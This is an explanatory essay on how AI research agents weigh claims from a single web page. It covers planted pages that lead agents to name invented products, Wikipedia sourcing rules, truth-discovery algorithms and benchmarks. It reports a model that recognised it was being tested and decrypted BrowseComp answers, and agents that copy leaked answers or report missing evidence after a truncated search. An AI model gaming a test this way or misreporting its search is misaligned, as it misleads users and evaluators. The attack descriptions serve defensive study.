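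The attacks' success also depended on the subject. Once an agent had retrieved the altered page, it named an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time, but an invented roadside assistance service at least 45% of the time. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, a nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of Co-STORM's reports. The researchers ran this test after moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit said people were already attempting such attacks there.

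The researchers then blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran Co-STORM again. No agent had named an invention without retrieving an altered page, so blocking those pages stops the attack completely. The table shows the resulting losses, averaged over the 176 questions.

| Measure | Before blocking | After blocking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 | −18% |
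| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 | −13% |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 | −6% |
| Variety of the sources' content | 0.604 | 0.585 | −3% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 | −1% |

The abstract describes this as a loss of quality, but the measured loss is very small. Zhang and colleagues also call the changes small, and warn that the measures are not very sensitive to which sources an agent used. The quality score came from an AI judge that rated each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. Such a judge is unlikely to detect that a report left out a fact. For example, if one Reddit user has explained which menu option reaches Xfinity's cancellation desk, a fluent report without that tip could still score 4.3.

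The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much useful information reports lose when pages are blocked. A better test would list true and useful facts that appear only on the blocked pages, then count how many still reach the report. The loss could also differ for other agents. Co-STORM ran no extra searches to replace the blocked pages, and Omni-Think might lose more because it retrieves about six pages per question.

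Blocking platforms is also a poor way to separate honest authors from dishonest ones. It removes a chemist's careful answer on Reddit but leaves the sensor maker's boast on its own website. A dishonest seller could get around the block by moving the same text from Reddit to a new website.

One finer filter removes text that is hard for a language model to predict, because some attacks on AI systems use garbled text. It would have made matters worse here. The planted advertisements were easier to predict than genuine posts, so the filter would tend to discard the posts and keep the advertisements.

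### Evidence from Wikipedia

A rule that every claim needs two independent sources would exclude far more than Reddit posts. No one has tested such a rule on research agents for long, but Wikipedia has used a similar one since 2006 to decide which subjects get articles.

Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a subject normally gets its own article only if reliable, independent sources have covered it in detail, and editors generally expect more than one such source. Press releases, technical manuals for products and the subject's own website don't count. Several publications by one organisation usually count as a single source. Wikipedia is described in the guideline as a "lagging indicator" because it covers a subject only after the outside world has noticed it.

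*The convergence of notability and verifiability on Wikipedia*, an essay on a personal website, traces Wikipedia's emphasis on sources to enthusiasts who used the site in its early years to promote their own theories of physics. Requiring published sources was a sensible response, since an amateur's theory that no physicist has discussed is almost certainly wrong. But a village shop's opening hours can easily be correct even if only the shop has published them.

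Wikipedia doesn't apply the rule to individual facts. Once a company qualifies for an article, the exception for self-description lets editors take its founding year from its own website, so an agent that required two sources for the year would be stricter than Wikipedia.

Even so, Wikipedia and its sister projects have large gaps. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examined the people in Wikidata, a database that Wikipedia and many other projects use. Women made up 28.1% of them, or 0.57 times the share that equal representation would give. This ratio was 0.27 for people with nationalities from the Global South and 0.07 for people born in rural places.

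These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from sourcing rules, because historical records cover some groups better than others and volunteers write about what interests them. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata, suggests that its notability requirement may keep out people with "everyday" occupations, but notes that occupation gaps are hard to measure.

Africa is an example of how several causes combine. The news site SciDev.Net reported that the continent accounts for less than 1% of Wikipedia's science coverage and 2% of its editors, according to an extract posted by the health forum HIFA (2025). In *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*, the researcher Job Mwaura blames foreign-owned journals that don't favour African work and governments that don't fund research. If journals ignore a laboratory, its own website may be the only account of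 its results, and an agent that requires two sources will then leave those results out of its answers too.

Editors may also apply the rule unevenly. *“Too Soon” to Count?*, from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, describes a study by Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi of academics whose Wikipedia pages editors had proposed for deletion. Editors often argue that it is "too soon" for an article because independent coverage is still thin. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) summarises the study as finding that editors were more likely to use this argument to delete pages about women who in fact had high coverage in search engines. Deciding what counts as enough coverage takes judgement, and a language model making the same decision could easily pick up the same bias.

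### Who a two-source rule excludes

A two-source rule most obviously hurts small organisations. For example, only the sensor maker has published its founding year. The rule also hurts speakers of less common languages, even when it accepts sources in any language. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that some of Wikipedia's language communities have relatively few news and scientific sources in their own language.

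Suppose each news outlet independently has a 30% chance of covering a certain kind of local event. In a language with 30 outlets, at least two will cover it more than 99.9% of the time. With only three outlets, at least two will cover it 22% of the time, and exactly one will cover it 44% of the time. A rule requiring reports from two outlets would therefore accept nearly all the reported events in the first language but reject about two-thirds of those in the second.

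Some knowledge has no written source. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that Wikipedia's requirement for published text excludes first-hand experience and marginalises the oral knowledge of indigenous peoples. If a community puts a recording of an elder on its own website, an agent can find it, but only as a single self-published source.

New research has a similar problem at first. Under Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not, the encyclopedia can report research once it has been published and become part of accepted knowledge. That may take years, which is longer than an agent's user can wait. Claims on specialist blogs may never be corroborated, because nobody repeats the measurements in a post about an obscure piece of laboratory equipment.

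AI developers are large and well known, but they are often the only source for tests of their own models. Anthropic disclosed in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) that its model had in some cases recognised that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers. This admission goes against Anthropic's interest, so it deserves a lot of weight, but a strict two-source rule would discard it.

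Other reports by developers need more care. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that OpenAI ran the model with its own software, and that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard software used for every developer. Both figures can be correct. An agent that refused to use OpenAI's page would miss the higher score, but repeating that score without describing the set-up would mislead a user comparing models. Digital Matters is a small blog, so the agent should also look for the result from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

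### Is no information better than misleading information?

The best-known defence of strictness is a 2006 message to Wikipedia's editors from its co-founder, Jimmy Wales. He wrote that having no information is better than having misleading or false information, and he wanted editors to remove unsourced claims instead of just marking them as needing a source.

One good argument for this is that readers who find a false answer usually stop looking, as the agents in *DRNOISE* did, whereas readers who find nothing know to look elsewhere. False claims also spread, as the name "Brazilian aardvark" did, and some damage people's reputations. But Wales was attacking unsourced rumours. The argument is weaker against a simple factual claim that a company makes about itself on its own website, because such claims are usually true.

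Wikipedia's "inclusionists", who want the encyclopedia to keep more articles, reply that a website has no shortage of space. The investor Paul Graham asked what harm it would do for an online reference work to have many articles that interest only a few people. They can do harm, because few people check an article that few people read, so it is a good place for a hoax.

Leaving out an uncorroborated source can also mislead users. If a user asks who repairs hearing aids in a small town, and the agent omits the only repairer because nobody else has written about the business, the user will probably conclude that there isn't one. The journalist Andrew Lih, a long-standing Wikipedia editor, used to favour deleting weak articles, but changed sides after another administrator quickly deleted Lih's article on Pownce, a new social network, as advertising.

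### Putting a price on each error

Whether to state a claim depends on how likely it is to be true and on what each error would cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, L the cost of stating it if it is false, and M the cost of leaving it out if it is true. Then

expected cost of stating the claim = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of leaving it out = p × M

Stating the claim is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than p × M, which happens when

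p > L ÷ (L + M)

Taken literally, Wales's principle sets M at zero, so the threshold is 100% and the agent should state only what is certain. If L is close to zero, as Graham's question suggests, the agent should state almost anything. Neither assumption is right for every claim.

A shop's address may appear only on the shop's own website. If the agent states the address and it is wrong, the user wastes a trip, which might cost €10. If the agent leaves out a correct address, the user has to go to another shop, which might cost €5. The agent therefore needs to be at least 67% confident (10 ÷ 15) to state the address. A shop has good reason to give its address correctly, so the agent might be 97% confident and should state it.

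Suppose a user asks for the dose of a drug, and the agent finds it only on a nurse's blog. Suppose also that a wrong dose would cause harm worth €50,000 on average, and that asking a pharmacist instead would cost the user €20 in time and trouble. The confidence threshold for stating the dose is then 50,000 ÷ 50,020, or 99.96%. Even if the agent is 98% sure that the blog is right, stating the dose has an expected cost of €1,000, compared with about €20 for leaving it out. The agent should send the user to the pharmacist or to the regulator-approved leaflet in the packet.

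The blog is more reliable than most pages on the web, and the agent may be more confident about the dose than about the shop's address. It should still leave out the dose, because a wrong dose would cost so much more than a wrong address. It could decide differently in an emergency with no pharmacist or leaflet within reach. If leaving out a correct dose would then cost €50,000, the same as including a wrong one, the confidence needed to include it drops to 50%.

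The same arithmetic shows when a blanket rule does more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 claims each appear on only one page. Of these, 800 are plain factual claims, 95% of which are true, and 200 are claims that would benefit their authors, 30% of which are true.

| Policy | False claims repeated | True claims left out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 180 | 0 |
| Reject only claims that benefit the author | 40 | 60 |
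| Reject everything | 0 | 820 |

Rejecting the self-interested claims avoids 140 falsehoods and loses 60 truths. Rejecting the plain facts as well avoids another 40 falsehoods but loses another 760 truths, or 19 for each falsehood avoided. Rejecting the plain facts is worthwhile only if repeating a falsehood does more than 19 times as much harm as leaving out a truth, which might be true of drug doses but not of founding years.

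L and M are hard to estimate. An agent seldom knows what the user will do with an answer, and a wrong address matters much more to an ambulance driver than to a shopper. Some of the harm also falls on people other than the user. A false report that a rival's sensor failed a test hurts the rival, and a small firm loses customers when it is left out. An agent that counted only harm to the user would set its threshold too low for accusations and too high for small businesses.

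### Attribution as a third option

The agent can also report the claim and attribute it to its source. If the sensor maker lists a university as a customer, the agent can write that the company lists the university as a customer, which is correct even if the university never bought anything.

Attribution reduces the harm of a false claim because it gives the reader a reason to be careful. It also makes a true claim less useful, since the reader may doubt it or have to check it. Let a be the share of L that remains when the agent attributes a false claim, and b the share of M that the reader still loses when the claim is true. Then

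expected cost of attributing the claim = (1 − p) × a × L + p × b × M

Suppose that L is four times M, that attribution removes 70% of the harm (so a is 0.3), and that it costs the reader 20% of the benefit (so b is 0.2). Without attribution, the agent would state the claim above 80% and leave it out below. With attribution available, the cheapest choice is:

- leave the claim out if its probability is below 60%;
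- attribute it between 60% and 93%;
- state it plainly above 93%.

If the agent is 85% confident that the university is a customer, it should include the claim and attribute it to its source. A strict two-source rule would have left the claim out.

Attribution is worth using only if a + b is less than 1, because otherwise either stating the claim without attribution or leaving it out is always at least as good. Attribution therefore helps little when readers ignore it. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the effect of the source's name vanished after four weeks, so a may rise with time as readers remember the claim and forget who made it.

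Accusations are a particular problem because they can do damage even when readers know who made them. If L is still four times M but attribution removes only 30% of the harm to the rival, the agent would need to be 78% confident to report the failed test even with attribution. The sensor maker's page alone justifies only 50% confidence in the failure, so the agent should leave the claim out. Attribution doesn't justify repeating the dose from the nurse's blog either. Even if it halved the harm from a wrong dose, the agent would need to be 99.94% confident to mention it.

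### Do benchmarks reward believing a lone page?

Every benchmark that scores agents' answers also sets L and M, whether or not its designers intended to. If the score is the percentage of correct answers, a wrong answer lowers it no more than a blank one does. L and the threshold are then both zero, so an agent should give its best guess however weak the evidence is.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp, one of the most widely used tests of research agents, as 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. Some answers may appear on only one obscure page, and an agent that required two sources would lose points on those questions.

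It is unclear how many points that would be. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes BrowseComp as a test of combining fragments of evidence from several websites, which differs from trusting a single page. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) found 232 questions whose answers English Wikipedia alone can fully support. Neither paper counted the questions that depend on one self-published page.

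BrowseComp is a weak test of belief for another reason. Each question gives several clues, and the question writer may have taken them all from one page. An agent that finds a page matching every clue can be fairly sure it is the right page, but if the clues came from there, the match doesn't show that the page is accurate. If the page were wrong, the official answer would be wrong too, and an agent that noticed the mistake and answered correctly would lose the point.

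Leaked answers make the problem worse. Anthropic reports that BrowseComp answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where an agent taking the test can find them. An agent that copies such an answer from a stranger's blog gets full marks, and checking it would not raise the score.

Current agents do very well. Steel.dev's leaderboard, which includes results up to autumn 2026, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2% and GPT-6 Astra second, and lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. These figures come largely from the developers. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, ran its own test in August 2026 and measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%. The developer's figure falls within that range, so this outside test supports it.

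With scores this high, deciding whether to believe an obscure page now matters more than finding it. A benchmark could test this by giving one point for a correct answer, none for declining to answer and minus four for a wrong answer. An agent would then do best by answering only when it was more than 80% confident. The questions would need to include some whose only source is a true page and some whose only source is a planted false page, so that an agent would lose points by trusting every page and earn none by trusting no page.

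### Why a fixed public threshold stops working

Developers who use a threshold have to turn it into a test that an agent can apply to a page, and authors can learn the test. Suppose an agent accepts any claim that appears on two websites with different owners. At first, perhaps 30% of true claims and 3% of false ones pass, which gives the test a likelihood ratio of 10.

Then the rule becomes public. Half of the authors whose false claims had failed the test pay someone to publish a second page, so about 52% of false claims now pass. Most honest companies have never heard of the rule, so the share of true claims that pass rises only to 40%. The likelihood ratio drops to about 0.8, which means passing the test is now slight evidence *against* a claim. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

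Wikipedia's experience shows how people try to satisfy such a rule. *Wikipedia Notability Requirements*, a page by a marketing firm called The Discoverability Company, offers to explain how clients who don't yet meet the requirements can "build toward" them. That can mean earning real coverage, but some coverage is for sale. *Notability quiz*, a copy of a Wikipedia training page, asks whether a company called Acme qualifies for an article based on several sources, including a profile on a *Forbes* blog and a review on a technology blog. The answer is no, partly because companies sponsor most such *Forbes* posts or supply the material for them, and often sponsor blog reviews too.

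Wikipedia can cope with this because its editors examine and argue about each source, and the guideline sets no fixed number of sources. An agent that only counts websites lacks that protection, as the synthetic-consensus attacks in SearchGEO showed. The effort also has plenty of money behind it, since Zhang and colleagues put the conventional search optimisation industry at more than $80 billion a year.

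Keeping the rule secret would help only a little, because sellers can ask an agent about their own product, change the page and ask again until the agent recommends it. Secrecy would also make it harder for honest authors to find out why an agent ignores them.

It is more useful to choose tests that are hard to fake even for a liar who knows about them. Creating a second website costs a few euros, but persuading a named laboratory to confirm a test that never happened is much harder. The agent should also require stronger evidence when the author has more to gain from a false claim. A dishonest author will fake whatever the agent requires as long as faking it costs less than the lie would earn, so a fixed requirement fails first for the most profitable lies. A lie about a shop's address would earn almost nothing, so the agent can keep the requirement for such claims low and publish it with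 little risk.

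## Can software rate sources and trace where a claim began?

When websites contradict each other, software can use the disagreements to estimate which sites are reliable. Computer scientists call this truth discovery. The software starts with no information about which sites are reliable or which claims are true. It scores each claim by the estimated reliability of the sites that make it, then re-estimates each site's reliability from the scores of its claims, and repeats both steps until the scores barely change.

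Suppose a directory, a magazine and a blog publish the founding years of three sensor firms:

| Site | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | 2005 | 2012 | 1998 |
| Magazine | 2005 | 2012 | not listed |
| Blog | 2009 | 2012 | 2001 |

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, introduced one way to do the arithmetic. Every site starts with the same trust score T, here 80%. If each firm could have started in any of 20 years, 19 of them are wrong, and a site's vote for a year is worth

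vote = 19 × T ÷ (1 − T)

A vote from a site with 80% trust is worth 76. The software scores each year by multiplying the votes of the sites that give it, and a year that no site gives scores 1. A year's probability is its score divided by the sum of the scores for all 20 years.

For firm 3, the years 1998 and 2001 have 76 each and the other 18 years have 1 each, so 1998 and 2001 each get 76 ÷ 170, or 45%. For firm 1, two sites give 2005, which gets 98%, and the blog gives 2009, which gets 1%. All three sites give 2012 for firm 2, so that year is almost certain.

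Next, the software sets each site's trust to the average probability of its claims. The directory rises to 81% and the magazine to 99%, but the blog falls to 49%. On firm 3, the directory's vote is now worth 81 and the blog's 18, which raises the probability that 1998 is correct to 69%.

| Round | Trust in directory | Trust in magazine | Trust in blog | Belief that firm 3 began in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
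| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| 2 | 81% | 99% | 49% | 69% |
| 3 | 90% | almost 100% | 38% | 85% |
| 4 | 95% | almost 100% | 35% | 93% |

More rounds raise the belief to nearly 100%. That is far too confident, because the only reason to prefer the directory to the blog is that the magazine agreed with the directory about a different firm.

### A claim with nothing to compare it with

A fourth website, the small sensor maker's, gives the company's founding year as 2011 and shares no claims with the other three. Its vote for 2011 counts as 76 and the 19 other possible years count as 1 each, so the probability of 2011 is 76 ÷ 95, or 80%. The software then updates the site's trust level to the average probability of its claims, which is again 80%, so further rounds change nothing. If the designers had started every site's trust level at 50%, the probability of 2011 would have stayed at 50%.

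A lone claim therefore gets the same score as its source, and the designers choose the score for a new site. The software would also give 80% to the company's statement that a rival's sensor failed a test. The earlier calculations gave 95% for the year and 50% for the failed test because they included what the company would gain from a false claim, which truth discovery leaves out.

TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2008, has the same limitation. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) explains that TruthFinder multiplies the chances that each source is wrong. If two sites with 80% trust make the same claim, the chance of error is 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the claim scores 96%, compared with 80% if only one of them makes it. TruthFinder also lets similar values support each other, so a site that gives the year as 2012 adds some support to 2011, but this doesn't help when no other site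 gives a year.

### Detecting copies

Multiplying the chances of error is valid only if the sites err independently. TruthFinder would rate a claim as practically certain if it appeared on ten sites with 80% trust, even if nine had copied the tenth.

The 2009 method looks for copying by checking whether two sites share *false* values, which suggest a shared origin. In one example from this research, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Three of them give the same wrong answers for three of the researchers, so a majority vote gets those researchers' employers wrong. Software that detects this pattern can count the three sources as roughly one.

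Shared errors don't show which site copied the other. The copying site may also have checked some of what it copied or added facts of its own, so ignoring everything on it would waste evidence.

A more serious problem is that the software needs to have identified the wrong answers before it can detect that two sites share them. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, shows that this reasoning becomes circular when the copies are in the majority. Their answers win the vote, so the software treats them as true and finds no shared errors. Someone who plants three pages on a subject with no other coverage has a majority from the start.

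Berti-Equille, who also worked on the 2009 method, studied the problem in AI agents that answer multiple-choice questions. Agents built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. The new method groups agents by their underlying model, or by how often they agree, right or wrong, and gives each agent in a group of k about 1/k of a vote. On 160 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 13 agents built on five models reached 71.6% accuracy with this method, compared with 62.4% under majority voting. On 10,000 questions, accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 67.4%.

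The improvement depended on which agents were in the pool. The largest group, six agents built on Llama 3.2, was also the least accurate, so giving its votes less weight helped. Across 2,852 smaller combinations of agents, discounting the largest group helped when that group was weaker than the others and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without the correct answers.

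Picking the agent that scored best on 20 questions with known answers beat every voting method for combining agents' answers on three of the four tests. Web pages differ from agents answering test questions, but developers could similarly check a sample of a site's claims against an official register. This would help most with sites that publish many facts of one kind, such as directories, and less with a small company's site, which has few facts to sample.

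### Google's attempt to score the web

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper, applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Earlier work had found that extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. The system therefore estimated separately whether a page contained a fact and whether the fact was true, so that a site wouldn't lose trust because software had misread it. Research agents need to make the same distinction, because a model can summarise a page incorrectly.

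The results show that trust scores can identify obscure but accurate sites, and that popularity is a poor substitute for accuracy. The researchers checked ten facts by hand from each of 100 random websites with trust scores above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Among 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

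However, Google's software had extracted hundreds to millions of facts from each of the accurate sites in that sample, so none of them was tiny. Only 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in the data yielded at least five facts that the system rated as correctly extracted. The default trust score for the rest was 0.8, as in the example above, and some versions of the system ignored sources whose scores never changed from the default.

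The system could also give one website separate scores for different kinds of fact, such as birth dates and birthplaces. An agent needs something similar to keep a company's correct address from making its accusations seem more credible. But one version of the system merged any group of fewer than five facts with other groups from the same site, so a small company's site would usually get a single score for everything.

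Outside knowledge improved the estimates here too. When Dong and colleagues at Google set each site's starting score from its record on facts in Freebase, a public database, the average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The improvement may be partly an artefact, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to check the estimates. The test also left out most facts that Freebase had no information about, so it couldn't measure accuracy on something like the sensor maker's founding year.

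Detecting copies across billions of pages remained unsolved in 2015. Researchers have since tried language models for resolving conflicts between sources. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) compares these models with truth-discovery algorithms on lists of book authors from 894 sources on AbeBooks.com and film details from 15 websites. Comparison works best in collections like these, where many sources describe the same items. *DataRecycle* (2026) lets users inspect the reliability estimates and the conflicts behind them, so they can at least see when there was nothing to compare a claim with.

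### Lists that people maintain

Wikipedia's editors rate sources by discussing them rather than by calculating a score. Since 2018, they have kept a list of "perennial sources", outlets whose reliability editors keep debating. Anyone can read the debates that led to each rating.

| Rating | How editors treat the source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Independent, with a reputation for checking facts | CNN, *The New York Times* |
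| Marginally reliable | No consensus, or it depends on the subject | *China Daily*, *National Review* |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid, and never use for claims about living people | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited | *Daily Mail*, RT |
| Blacklisted | On the spam blacklist, usually because people kept adding links to it | OpIndia, Natural News |

Wikipedia's editors allow even a deprecated source to support uncontroversial statements about itself, just as they allow a company's website to. They banned the *Daily Mail* for most purposes in 2017, for example, but it can still be cited for such statements about the newspaper.

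The ratings can also depend on subject and date, which a single trust score can't capture. Editors rate the technology website CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, but generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-generated articles. They consider *Rolling Stone* generally unreliable on politically and socially sensitive issues. They rate the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and generally reliable on most other subjects. They accept its database of hate symbols as evidence that a symbol exists, but not for the symbol's history.

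This precision takes a lot of work. The debate about the Anti-Defamation League involved 120 editors over two months, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the result. Editors will never do this for a small sensor maker, so the list has no rating for it or most other small sites. An agent should treat an unlisted site as unknown (F in the Admiralty code), not unreliable.

A list of bad sources is useful against outlets that have misled people for years, but it gives little protection against a newly registered site that nobody has had time to rate. The ratings also reflect the community that made them. For example, Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English Wikipedia mostly rejects.

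### Proof of who published something, and when

Software can sometimes establish who published a page even when it can't judge the content. A domain record shows when somebody registered the web address and occasionally names that person, though many owners use a privacy service to conceal their identity. The certificate that lets a browser make a secure connection usually proves only that the site's operator controls the address. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a text and that nobody has changed it since. None of this is evidence that the text is true, because people can sign false statements too.

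Proof of authorship helps an agent more with some claims than with others. It helps a great deal with a returns policy or a company's admission of fault, but adds almost nothing to a company's boast that its sensor is the most accurate.

Archived copies can help an agent judge why a claim was made as well as when. If a 2013 copy of the sensor maker's site gives 2011 as the founding year, nobody can have written that page to fool today's research agents. If the statement about the rival's failed test first appears in a copy made the week before the rival launched a new product, the agent has another reason to be cautious.

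The earliest archived copy of a page shows only that the page existed by then, and it may be much older. An archive may have few copies of a small site, or none. An old registration date doesn't prove that today's owner is the original one, since scammers buy web addresses that companies have abandoned.

Signatures could also make it easier to build a track record. A specialist who signed every post with the same key for ten years could move to a new website and keep the reputation earned on the old one, though an honest newcomer would still have no record.

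### What developers tell agents about sources

Designers of research agents have begun to combine source scores with records of where each finding came from. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026) built one such system, *VeriTrace*, at the University of Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich. A reading model extracts findings from each page and must supply an exact quotation of 200 to 500 characters for each one. The system drops any finding without a quotation and stores the rest with the quotation, a summary, the page's address and the question the finding answers. When another model writes a section of the report, it receives only the quotations chosen for that section, and a filter deletes any citation to other material.

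A record that links each sentence in the report to its source page largely solves the problem of short notes that omit where a claim came from. But it doesn't show where that page got the claim. If a trade website rewrote a sensor maker's press release, the record leads to the trade website and has no field for the company that made the claim or what it stood to gain.

VeriTrace also scores each page's credibility from 1 to 5, using three ratings by the reading model:

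credibility = 0.40 × authority + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.25 × purpose

The instructions for rating authority conflict when the source is a company's website. They assign 5 to a primary source or an "official organisational publication", and 1 to a page that is "self-published with no editorial gate". The sensor maker's site fits both descriptions. Suppose the model gives the site 3 for accuracy and, because the company has something to sell, 2 for purpose. With 5 for authority, the page scores 3.55, just above the pass mark of 3.5, and the agent builds on it if it is the only relevant page. With 1 for authority, the page scores 1.95, and the agent searches for a different kind of source to check it.

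The agent should accept the founding year and reject the statement about the rival, but VeriTrace gives both the same credibility score because it rates whole pages rather than individual claims.

When a relevant source has low credibility, Zhao and colleagues tell the agent to prefer primary documents to news, peer-reviewed work to blogs, and official sources to secondary ones. If a further search also finds only weak sources, the agent accepts the relevant ones and relies on how many there are. This rule lets the agent answer questions on subjects that no authority covers, but someone could exploit it by planting several pages.

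Common advice is to prefer original sources to aggregators, because an aggregator may introduce mistakes when it copies a claim. Anthropic added its guidance on source quality because early versions of its agent favoured content farms. The verification prompt in the tests of planted documents accepted a single primary source.

But this advice only covers where an agent should read a claim, not whether to believe it. An agent given any instruction that treats "original" as a mark of reliability, as that prompt does, would give more weight to the sensor maker's accusation as well as its stated founding year, and to an invented study as well as a real one.

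Zhao and colleagues tested VeriTrace on 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and 102 business questions from DeepConsult. Its best version scored 55.8 on DeepResearch Bench, where 50 means a report as good as the expert reference. That version's citations were accurate 73% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemini Deep Research, so storing exact quotations did not by itself produce the most accurate citations. The comparison is imprecise because the systems used different models.

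Neither benchmark included planted false pages, so the results don't show whether the credibility score protects against them. When the researchers removed the whole feedback signal that includes credibility, the overall score fell by about two points. That signal also covers relevance and access to pages, so the drop can't be attributed to credibility alone.

Other evidence suggests that asking a model to rate its sources may achieve little. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated its documents for trustworthiness before it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. That test had no planted documents either, and its subjects are well covered, so there may have been little to gain.

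*Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a research paper into claims and evidence, which web-browsing agents then score. If one part has a low score, the system lowers its confidence in everything that depends on it. This step would be useful in any research agent. An agent's advice to avoid the rival's sensor, for example, should likewise be weaker if it depends on a single accusation. But the credibility score ranks journals above blogs, so it again rates the type of publication more than the claim. In a pilot on 104 papers, the system agreed only moderately with rough labels of the papers' quality.

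### Checking a report against the wider literature

Tracing a claim to its source does not show that the source is right, so Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker that looks beyond a report's own citations. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks detailed questions about each one. It then labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

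To test such checkers, the researchers assembled 944 claims from 20 AI-written reports. Even specialists with PhD-level expertise, working alone in their own fields, correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing evidence that AI agents had found.

The results show the two errors that a research agent must balance. All the checkers below ran on the same model, GPT-4.1.

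| Checker | Share of supported claims it accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| SAFE | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 88.2% | 85.7% |

VeriScore and SAFE, which match claims against short extracts from search results, rejected about 60% of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues explain that such checkers often label a claim unsupported when their searches fail. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every supported claim, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. DeepFact-Eval did much better overall and cost $1.16 per claim. Its lead may be somewhat overstated, because the specialists who settled the benchmark's answers had reviewed evidence from DeepFact-Eval.

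The researchers wrote the test's 120 deliberate errors into the reports and planted nothing on the web, so a checker could expose an error by finding accurate documents. If the errors had come from planted web pages, the checker might have found the page that misled the first agent and counted it as support.

For scoring, the researchers also combined contradicted and inconclusive claims under the label "unsupported". If a developer showed only that label, users could not tell whether an official register lists a different founding year for the sensor maker or the search found no other record of the year.

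## How should an agent report a claim that rests on one source?

Once an agent has decided how far to believe a lone page, it still has to choose its words. It can state the claim as fact with a link, attribute it to its author, attribute it and add that a search found no independent support, or leave it out. For three of the sensor maker's claims, the four versions might read like this:

| Version | (b) Founding year | (c) Most accurate cheap sensor | (d) University as customer |
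|---|---|---|---|
| Fact with a link | The company started in 2011. | The company makes the most accurate cheap sensor. | The university uses the company's sensors. |
| Attributed | The company gives 2011 as its founding year. | The company describes its sensor as the most accurate cheap one. | The company lists the university as a customer. |
| Attributed, with a search note | The company gives 2011 as its founding year. I searched trade directories and found no other record. | The company describes its sensor as the most accurate cheap one. I found no independent test of it. | The company lists the university as a customer. I found no mention of the company on the university's website. |
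| Left out | No founding year | No claim about accuracy | No customers |

The agent only needs to state the founding year plainly and link to the company's page, which justifies about 95% confidence. Adding that a search found no other source would be true but misleading, because it suggests that a small firm's founding year ought to appear elsewhere. The year is worth attributing to the company if it looks suspiciously early or if the user is about to put it in a contract.

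The agent should normally attribute the customer claim to its source. If the user is choosing the sensor because a university supposedly uses it, the agent should also add the search note and suggest emailing the university. Universities rarely publish lists of their suppliers, so finding no mention of the sensor is weak evidence against the claim.

The boast doesn't belong in a general description of the company. But if the user asks whether to buy the sensor, the version with the search note is the most useful, because a buyer needs to know that nobody seems to have tested it. Attribution alone would just repeat the advertisement.

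The choice of verb also affects how reliable a claim sounds. "The company claims it started in 2011" suggests doubt the agent doesn't have, while "the company revealed that its sensor is the most accurate" presents the boast as true. "Gives", "lists" and "describes" avoid both problems.

### Finding nothing and failing to look

A search note is honest only if the search took place. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes agents that divide an investigation among several workers, each with a limit on how many times it can use its tools. The software cuts off a worker at its limit, so part of the investigation never happens. The agent writing the answer then sees no evidence from that part and could easily report that none exists.

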